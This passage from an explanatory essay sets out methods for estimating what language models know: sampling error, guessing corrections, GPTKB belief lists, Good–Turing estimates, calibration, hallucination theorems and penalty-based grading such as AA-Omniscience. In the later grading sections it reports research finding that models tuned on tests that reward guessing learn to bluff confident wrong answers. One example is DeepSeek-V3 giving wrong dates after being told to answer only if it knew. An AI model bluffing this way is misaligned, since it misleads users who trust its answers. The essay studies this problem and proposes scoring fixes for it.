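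The measure separates machines that a count can't, but it tests only one mathematical ability. A machine that learned all of chemistry but no new names for ordinals would keep the same score. A machine with a higher score also doesn't necessarily know everything a lower-scoring one knows. Alexander calls the score a level of intelligence and compares it to IQ, which also ranks people in a single order although they are good at different things. The score doesn't account for errors, because the machines know nothing false.

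## Estimating the overlap from a sample of questions

An examiner can rarely ask about every fact in the truth set and must choose some of them. The share of right answers estimates coverage only if the chosen facts are a fair sample of the whole set. The simplest way to get one is to list the facts and draw from the list at random, so that each has the same chance of being chosen.

Suppose a domain contains a million facts, and a machine gets 600 right out of 1,000 drawn at random. Its estimated coverage is 60%, and its estimated overlap is 600,000 facts. A second draw would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

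√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0155

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. About 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is therefore about three points either way, and the overlap is probably between 570,000 and 630,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the 1,000 questions are about 100 people, and the machine knows either all ten facts about a person or none, the test is only as informative as 100 separate questions, and the margin is almost ten points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating related questions as a cluster, and reports that this can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. As a result, small differences between models often mean little. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public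 comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

The margin covers only error from the random choice of questions. If the examiner took all 1,000 questions from Wikipedia, the estimate of 60% applies only to facts in Wikipedia, and adding more questions from Wikipedia won't extend it to other facts.

### Correcting for guesses

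A machine that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may still pick the right option. If each question has n options, and the machine picks one at random whenever it doesn't know, then

coverage = (right answers − wrong answers / (n − 1)) / number of questions

If the machine gets 600 four-option questions right and 400 wrong, its corrected coverage is (600 − 133) / 1,000, or about 47%. This would mean that it knew 467 answers and guessed the other 533, getting a quarter of those right. The correction widens the margin of error from three percentage points to four.

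The formula assumes that the machine either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A machine that can always rule out two of the four options, and then guesses, gets half the questions right. The formula gives a coverage of 33%, although the machine doesn't know a single answer outright. False beliefs make the estimate too low. If the machine knew 600 answers and held a definite false belief about each of the other 400, it never guessed, so its coverage is 60% and the formula shouldn't have subtracted anything for guessing. This case is realistic, because test writers often base the wrong options on common mistakes.

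If every machine answers every question, the correction can't change their order, because the corrected score rises whenever the raw score does. It can change the order when machines may abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this with 31 models on three tests, telling them that they would lose 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer, so that a blind guess was worth nothing on average. The ranking hardly changed, though it changed more when the models had to list the options they thought were wrong, which gives credit for partial knowledge.

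### Popular and rare facts

Most tests do not sample randomly from all the facts about a topic. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) observed that popular subjects often dominated existing question sets, and introduced PopQA, which draws facts at random from Wikidata across 16 types of relation. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted subjects into three groups by popularity and sampled from each. GPT-4 scored lower on each less popular group and averaged only 31% overall.

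An average like this depends on how much weight each group gets. Suppose a machine knows 90% of the facts about popular subjects, 50% of those about moderately popular ones and 10% of those about obscure ones. Three examiners who weight these groups differently could report very different scores.

| Subjects | Machine's coverage | Share of test: equal groups | Share of test: all facts | Share of test: users' questions |
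|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90% | 33% | 5% | 80% |
| Middling | 50% | 33% | 15% | 15% |
| Obscure | 10% | 33% | 80% | 5% |
| Score | | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The machine is the same each time, and each score is a sound estimate for the population its questions were drawn from. Only the 20% score estimates coverage of the whole domain, because only that examiner gave every fact the same chance of selection.

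*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that common questions now do little to separate the best models, because the models increasingly give the same answers. Questions about rare facts still separate them. Li used a test of obscure facts to estimate model size, and divided its questions into seven tiers. On the sixth, GPT-5.5 got 67.4% right, GPT-5 43.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 20.3%. On the seventh and hardest, the leading models got 22–28%, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.5's overall score was still 82.6%, because that score is a plain average of all seven tiers, including the easy ones. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

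Li's tiers depend on what particular models know. A question went into the sixth tier if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and a slightly weaker model, Kimi K2.5, did not. Gemini models therefore scored up to 94% there, and Li left them out of the comparison. Refusals also distort the results. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% overall in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to the later model declining more questions. A low score on rare facts may also reflect the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found rather than a lack of stored facts.

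Choosing questions that models get wrong has a similar effect. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes writing more than 100 questions in the style of SimpleQA and keeping those that at least one model had failed. These turned out to be easier than SimpleQA's questions, because OpenAI had used stronger models as the filter. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.7% of the FlagEval questions right in a single run, compared with 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified.

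### Test questions in the training data

Test designers usually publish the answers so that others can repeat the test. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Beyond Questions* that developers may then collect those answers along with other web pages and train the next model on them.

A machine that learned an answer this way may well believe it, in which case the overlap has grown. But the question no longer represents the untested facts. In the million-fact domain, a machine that learned the 400 answers it had missed would raise its overlap only from 600,000 to 600,400, while its score would rise from 60% to 100%.

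If a share c of the questions leaked into the training data and the machine gets all of those right, its expected score is c + (1 − c)k, where k is its coverage of the domain. With 20% of the questions leaked and a true coverage of 60%, the score would be 68%. An examiner who knew which questions had leaked could drop them, but outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. It is safer to keep the questions private, as TheoPhysEval did. The examiner can also write new questions by the same rule and see whether the score falls.

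Learning the same facts from an encyclopaedia doesn't bias the estimate, because the encyclopaedia covers tested and untested facts alike. Li excluded one intermediate case, questions about machine-learning researchers, whose work is so common in the training data that models are unusually accurate about them.

### Sampling the belief set

A fixed test can reveal only beliefs that its designer thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They instead have the model list its own beliefs, and then they check a sample of the list. The overlap equals the size of B times belief accuracy, and also the size of T times coverage, so in principle an examiner can estimate it by sampling either the model's beliefs or the facts.

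Their system, GPTKB, builds the list in four steps:

1. It asks the model for everything it knows about one subject, in the form of triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for obscure ones.
2. It asks the model which objects in those triples are named things, such as people or places.
3. It asks about each of those in the same way, and continues outwards.
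4. It merges duplicates.

The first run used GPT-4o-mini and started from Vannevar Bush, reaching MIT in one step and Alan Turing in two. The researchers stopped it after ten rounds, which cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples. To check the triples, another model compared a sample of 1,000 with web search results. It classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. "Plausible" means that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim, so belief accuracy could be from 31% to over 90%.

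| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| Judged true | 31% | 75% | 93–95% |
| Estimated true triples | 31 million | 75 million | 36 million |

The last row multiplies the number of triples by the share judged true. These figures are better read as rough minimums for what each model would assert than as evidence that GPT-5.1 knows half as much as GPT-4.1. The size of each list depends on when the researchers stopped and how they handled duplicates, and the newest list probably lacks many rare facts.

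In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) contrast the 75% for GPT-4.1 with its 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The exam score measures accuracy on questions that people chose, whereas the 75% measures accuracy on claims that the model generated itself. Surprisingly, accuracy held steady as the list reached subjects that were less often in Wikidata. The researchers examined 50 claims that they couldn't verify, and 32 were about real subjects but had the wrong object, such as William McKinley representing Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of its 17th.

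Version 2.0 deals with names that have several meanings. A list that relies on names alone mixes up Munich the city with *Munich* the film, and counts Île-de-France and the Île-de-France region as two places. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had the model write a short description of each new thing and compare it with similar entries already on the list. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million things. It also reduced the number of Eurozone members on the list from 365 to 30. The real number is 21.

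People judged 94.5% of 200 triples true, and a model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 true. The same researchers report in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) that the second figure fell to 80.0% when the model couldn't see the description of the subject. Some of the drop presumably came from confusion over what the triples meant, so measured belief accuracy depends partly on how much context the judge has. The latest system in the series, *GPTKB Studio* (2026), builds such lists for any model and topic.

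The lists also vary from run to run. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) repeated smaller runs with GPT-4.1-mini on three topics. On ancient Babylon, the runs produced lists of similar length, but the average Jaccard ratio between the names on two lists was only 0.33, the ratio for two equally long lists that share half their members. Some of the differences were only in wording. Popular subjects recurred more reliably than obscure ones. Several other models never finished their lists, so the size of B has no clear value for them. Llama 4 Scout had named 440,000 things after four days and was still going, and a smaller model kept adding syllables to a king's name.

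To measure coverage as well, *Beyond Questions* adds a list of truths from Wikipedia and other websites, averaging 110 facts per subject. It tested 20 models on 500 subjects. GPT-5.4 had a belief accuracy of 84.4% but covered only 26.4% of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, at 34.9%. These figures probably understate what the models know, because asking a model for everything it knows mostly measures how much it reports. More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.6's coverage from 17.2% to 30.6%, and much of the gain came from leaving fewer subjects blank (15 instead of 90). In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect was due to caution rather than ignorance.

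### Estimating what the model never says

Statisticians can estimate how much longer such a list would grow with the Good–Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of items that have turned up only once or twice to estimate how many haven't turned up at all. The estimate of missing Wikidata entries relied on the same idea.

Suppose a model names a theorem 100 times, and its answers include 28 different theorems.

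| Times named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of theorems | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance that the next answer is a new theorem is about 12/100, because if we set aside one of the 100 answers at random, there is a 12/100 chance that its theorem is missing from the other 99.

If nₛ is the number of theorems named exactly s times, the expected number of new theorems in t times as many further answers is

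t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − t⁴·n₄ + …

For another 100 answers, t is 1 and the estimate is 12 − 6 + 4 − 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 8. For another 200, t is 2 and the formula gives about −16.8 million, because the theorem named 24 times contributes −2²⁴. Practical versions therefore shrink the later terms and drop those beyond a cutoff.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) apply a smoothed version to nine language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, kept only the names they could find on Wikipedia or two mathematical websites, and merged names that led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. The table gives the results for items with "theorem" in the name.

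| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Rank by number named | Rank by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 8 | 9 |
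| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 9 | 7 |

Seven of the nine models changed rank, though only GPT-3.5 and Gemini moved more than one place. GPT-4o overtook GPT-3.5, as expected of a newer model. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than a sixth of that for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, probably because Claude kept naming the same famous theorems rather than because it knew so few. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in reply to one prompt, which depends on how varied its answers are as well as on what it knows. Clearer instructions and more random sampling both raised the estimates.

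The estimate assumes that each theorem turns up independently and at a constant rate. A list of 20 breaks this assumption if the model avoids repeating itself within the list. The estimate is also very sensitive to mistakes in sorting the answers. If the examiner mistakes an unusual name for a new theorem, or accepts an invented theorem, the answer usually counts as a theorem named once, and those raise the estimate most. A theorem that the model would recognise but never name in reply to this prompt doesn't affect the estimate. GPTKB's lists don't suit the method, because each question depends on earlier answers.

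Li and colleagues checked their estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended to at most three times as many answers as the method had been given. The published totals extend to 100 times as many, where the uncertainty is greater. The estimate can be much larger than the count. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of the 11,872 diseases in a standard medical catalogue, or 15%, and the method estimated a total of 7,564, or 64%. An examiner could test that estimate by drawing a few hundred diseases from the catalogue at random and asking the model about each one.

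## Confidence, calibration and the overlap

The overlap measure treats belief as all or nothing, although a machine can be surer of some things than of others. A machine's confidence in a proposition is the probability it assigns to that proposition being true. The usual way to turn confidences into a belief set B is to choose a threshold, such as 75%, and include every proposition the machine holds with at least that much confidence. Philosophers call this rule the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The rule discards information about confidence that an examiner may want. Hunt's method asks people how sure they are of each answer and produces several scores per person instead of one.

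### Beliefs above a threshold

Suppose a machine considers 400 statements. It holds 100 of them at 95% confidence, 100 at 80%, 100 at 60% and 100 at 30%. In these groups, 95, 80, 60 and 30 statements respectively are true, so 265 of the 400 are true.

| Threshold | Beliefs | Overlap | Coverage | Belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 36% | 95% |
| 75% | 200 | 175 | 66% | 88% |
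| 50% | 300 | 235 | 89% | 78% |

The overlap more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the machine is the same. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the overlap, so a developer who wanted the largest overlap would set it at zero and treat all 400 statements as beliefs. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the formula leaves out.

A threshold can also produce beliefs that can't all be true. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. A machine that knows these facts is 99.9% confident that any given ticket will lose. With a threshold of 99%, it believes that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. Raising the threshold to 99.95% solves the problem for this lottery, but not for one with 10,000 tickets. A threshold of 100% would solve it for both but leave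 the machine with hardly any beliefs about the world.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author believes each claim in a book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. If the author is 99% confident of each of 300 claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the author should be 95% confident that the book contains an error. With a threshold of 90% for belief, the author believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false.

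Kyburg concluded that someone can reasonably believe two things without believing that both are true. This suits the overlap measure, which counts beliefs one at a time. Of the machine's 1,001 beliefs about the lottery, 1,000 are true. The contradiction causes a problem only if the examiner also credits the machine with whatever follows from its beliefs, since contradictory beliefs imply every statement.

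But the machine also gets 999 true beliefs from the lottery without knowing which ticket will win. The same can happen with ordinary facts. A machine that knows nothing about a person's birthday can be 99.7% confident that it isn't 1 January, and likewise for every other date, which adds 364 true beliefs and one false one. An examiner can prevent this by asking only for the date.

### Calibration and knowledge

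A machine is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, as in the example with 400 statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the idea with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

If a calibrated machine holds n statements at confidence c, about c × n of them are true. Adding these up over every level of confidence gives

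expected number of truths = Σ c(p)

where c(p) is the machine's confidence in proposition p, and the sum runs over all the statements it considers. In the example, 95 + 80 + 60 + 30 = 265. If the sum covers only statements above the threshold, it gives the expected overlap. An examiner who was sure that a machine was calibrated could therefore estimate |B ∩ T| without checking a single belief. The same sum makes the preface less puzzling. The author should expect 297 of the 300 claims to be true, so it is reasonable to be confident of each one and still expect a few mistakes.

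A machine can be calibrated and still know nothing. Suppose three new machines, D, E and F, judge the same 100 statements, half of which are true.

- Machine D gives every statement 50%.
- Machine E gives 90% to fifty statements, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 are true.
- Machine F sorts the statements exactly as machine E does, but gives the two groups 100% and 0%.

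In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that responds to both knowledge and calibration:

Brier score = Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)² / n

Here cᵢ is the confidence in statement i, yᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false, and n is the number of statements. A lower score is better. Machine D is always off by 0.5, so it scores 0.25. Machine E is off by 0.1 on 90 statements and by 0.9 on ten, so it scores (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100, or 0.09. Machine F is exactly right on 90 and off by 1 on ten, so it scores 0.10.

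Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of statements that are true, so it doesn't depend on the machine. To calculate the other two parts, we group the statements by the confidence the machine gave them. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of truths in a statement's group and b. It measures how well the machine separates truths from falsehoods. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the machine's confidence in a statement and the share of truths in that statement's group.

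| | Machine D | Machine E | Machine F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Overlap with a threshold of 80% | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Overlap with a threshold of 95% | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Machine D is perfectly calibrated but can't tell truths from falsehoods. It is like a forecaster who gives the average yearly chance of rain every day, a forecast that Kalai and Vempala describe as trivially calibrated. Machines E and F separate truths from falsehoods equally well, and they have the same overlap if the threshold is 80%. If the threshold is 95%, machine E has no beliefs, and machine F ranks first only because it is overconfident.

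The confidences of all three machines add up to 50, the correct number of truths, so we can't use this total to tell which machine knows more. The sum over beliefs is more useful. With a threshold of 80%, machine E's confidences correctly predict an overlap of 45, while machine F's predict 50.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than ignorance. Changing machine F's 100% to 90%, and its 0% to 10%, would turn it into machine E without teaching it any facts. Kalai and Vempala note that simple adjustments like this can calibrate any predictor. No such adjustment could turn machine D into machine E, because machine D gives every statement the same number.

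The Brier score penalizes machine F's overconfidence only slightly, but other scores penalize it heavily. Under the earlier formula for bits learned, machine D scores 0 bits and machine E scores 53 of a possible 100. Machine F's complete certainty gives it a score of negative infinity, and even if it gave 99.99% and 0.01% instead, it would score about −33 bits, which is worse than knowing nothing.

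A machine's assurance that it is calibrated is little evidence that it is. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, distinguishes being sure that one's forecasts are calibrated from having calibrated forecasts. A result by the statistician Philip Dawid implies that a forecasting machine will be sure of its calibration whether or not it is calibrated. Kim proves, under some assumptions, that a machine that has learned the true probabilities must be calibrated. The reverse doesn't hold, because the forecaster who gives one number for the whole year can be calibrated without having learned the true probabilities. An examiner therefore has to compare a machine's confidences with the facts before relying on their sum.

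### Whether models know what they know

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied this question in language models in 2022. Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then give a useful estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers trained some models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions were good on familiar kinds of tasks but less well calibrated on new ones.

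Later training can reduce calibration. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives a numerical reward to each answer a model produces and makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right, often worsens a model's calibration because the model loses nothing by guessing. It proposes having the model state its confidence and including a Brier score in the reward. For example, suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that result. If its real chance of being right is p, it does best to state p, and its expected reward is then p².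 Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The paper reports that this method improves both accuracy and calibration.

For the newest models, the available evidence is mostly about whether they decline questions they can't answer. AA-Omniscience measures this with its hallucination rate, the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of about 57%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

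A model can have a low hallucination rate without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the rates don't show that the Gemini models have this ability and the others lack it. If a model answers 100 questions, 60 rightly and 40 wrongly, its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declined half of the questions at random, it would have 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 questions declined, and its rate would fall to 20/70, or 29%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything.

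A high rate doesn't prove overconfidence either. A calibrated machine that is 60% sure of every answer should answer all 100 questions if a wrong answer loses no more points than a right one gains, and its rate would also be 100%. To measure self-knowledge, an examiner would also need to find out how often the withheld answers would have been right, for instance by asking the machine for an answer and a confidence level on every question.

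### Calibration and false statements

Kalai and Vempala proved that a certain kind of calibration forces a language model to make false statements. Their definition applies to the text a model generates, not to the confidence it reports. A model is calibrated in this sense if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Some of these will be absent from the training text. The Good–Turing method uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in training to estimate how much of future text will consist of unseen facts. A calibrated model must give unseen claims roughly that much total probability. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the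 true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

rate of false claims ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where M is the share of the n training facts that appear exactly once, and the fraction compares the number of facts with the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind. Suppose that M is 50%, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and the training text contains 100 million facts. The last two terms come to only 0.1 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would make false claims at least 49.9% of the time when it generates claims of this kind.

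The proof of this version makes several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- The training text contains no false claims.
- There are many more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- Once training is over, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true.

The first two assumptions are simplifications, and real text that contains falsehoods would presumably lead to more mistakes. The third assumption matters more than it seems, because some questions have few wrong answers. A birthday has only 364, so the third term in the formula is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the theorem gives no useful limit if M is 20%. The fourth assumption fails when patterns help predict the facts. If a person has the same lunch every day, for example, a model that learns this will make fewer mistakes.

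Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They first link false statements to a true/false test. Half of the test statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and the rest are falsehoods drawn at random from N possible ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/N.

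1. Suppose the model accepts a share f of the falsehoods. There are f × N of these, and the model generates each with a probability above 1/N, so together they take up more than f of its output.
2. Suppose it rejects a share g of the valid statements. If the model is calibrated, statements below the cutoff take up as much of its output as they do of real text, which is g. Each valid statement below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/N. If valid statements are rare compared with falsehoods, they can fill little of this space, and falsehoods must fill the rest.
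3. The falsehoods in steps 1 and 2 lie on opposite sides of the cutoff, so none of them counts twice. Falsehoods therefore take up at least about f + g of the output.

The model's error rate on the test is (f + g)/2, because the two halves of the test have equal weight. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements must therefore make false statements at least about 20% of the time. In this sense, generating true statements is harder than recognising them.

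For arbitrary facts, they derive a sharper limit:

rate of false answers ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration

Here s is the share of the n training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If a fifth of 100 million examples each contain the only mention of someone's birthday, a calibrated model will answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. Some calibrated model would keep the error rate to about 20%, so the 18% minimum could not be raised by much.

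A model needn't be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no false statements, and its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text. They therefore say that false statements are inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training on text. That training naturally produces calibration. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. Later training can change a model's calibration, as it did with GPT-4.

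The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would make mistakes about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted letters by spelling words out. Both models had the facts they needed, so DeepSeek-V3 failed because of its method. The original theorem is hard to test on real models, because each fact can be worded in so many ways that measuring calibration over facts may be impractical.

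Under the overlap measure, a model can also make a false statement without holding a false belief. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability will name the wrong birthday almost every time, but its confidence in each date is below 0.3%. If the examiner counts only claims held with at least 50% confidence as beliefs, none of these dates enters B. If the examiner counts whatever the model says as a belief, almost every answer adds a false belief to B. The theorem therefore limits belief accuracy only when the examiner counts whatever the model says.

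### Right-or-wrong grading and the cost of a mistake

A model with no settled belief could answer "I don't know", but most tests favor guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Machine C from the original 100-fact example gave 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and left 30 questions unanswered. If it guessed on those 30 and got three right, its coverage would rise from 60% to 63%, but its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 37.

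Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing, so the models learn to bluff as students do in exams. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might still score less than a flawed answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

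They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets t = k / (1 + k), which gives

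k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but 2 points corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests sets the threshold at the chance of a lucky guess.

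The choice of penalty affects the ranking of the original machines A, B and C.

| Threshold | Points lost per mistake | Machine A (40 right, 0 wrong) | Machine B (60 right, 40 wrong) | Machine C (60 right, 10 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 3 | 40 | −60 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | −300 | −30 |

Machine A scores higher than machine B once the penalty for a mistake exceeds half a point, and higher than machine C once it exceeds 2 points. The table assumes that the machines give the same answers whatever the penalty. If machine C were told that the penalty was 9 points, it might withhold its less certain answers and score much higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to include the threshold. Otherwise a model may score low only because it was more or less cautious than the examiner wanted.

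Stating the threshold also lets an examiner construct B without seeing any confidences. If a calibrated model follows the instruction to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, its answers are its beliefs at that threshold. Repeating the test at 50% and 90% would show how the overlap and belief accuracy change, as in the example with 400 statements. Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust behavioural calibration, and leave open whether existing models have it. The test would also expose overconfidence, since a model that was 90% confident in answers that were right only 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.6 points per answer with a penalty of 3.

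### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience implements part of this proposal. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and to decline rather than be wrong, but it doesn't state the threshold. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure will therefore follow the instruction but miss points it could have gained.

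Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write the questions from professional and academic sources in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The system revised or removed unclear questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers until it specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also checked the questions against models from several companies to make sure they were difficult. The models had no search tools, and another model marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When one question asked for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" was correct, "25" was partially correct and "28.0" was incorrect.

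At the launch in November 2025, models ranked very differently by the index than by accuracy, this test's name for coverage. Index values in the table are rounded, and missing values are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 5 |
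| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku correctly answered fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5 but ranked above it on the index because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the Claude models' lead to low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of the OpenAI and xAI models mainly to accuracy. Whether it is more useful to rank models by accuracy or by the index depends on whether anyone will check the answers. GPT-5 would be more useful to someone who checks them, but Claude 4.5 Haiku would less often mislead someone who doesn't.

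The company revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 removed published questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the new version, all private. Publishing some of the old questions seems to have done little harm, since the average score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

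Claude Fable 5.2, at three effort settings, now takes the top three places for both accuracy and the index. Claude Fable 5 led the older version with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%, compared with 67 and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 now. The real improvement is probably larger, since Artificial Analysis says most models score lower on the new version. Among other companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest accuracy.

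The agreement about first place depends on the penalty. If each mistake cost 3 points instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. Gemini 4 Carbon, with its 4% hallucination rate, would then overtake Claude Fable 5.2 if it got more than about half of the questions right. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, because it might have declined more questions if the prompt had mentioned a heavier penalty.

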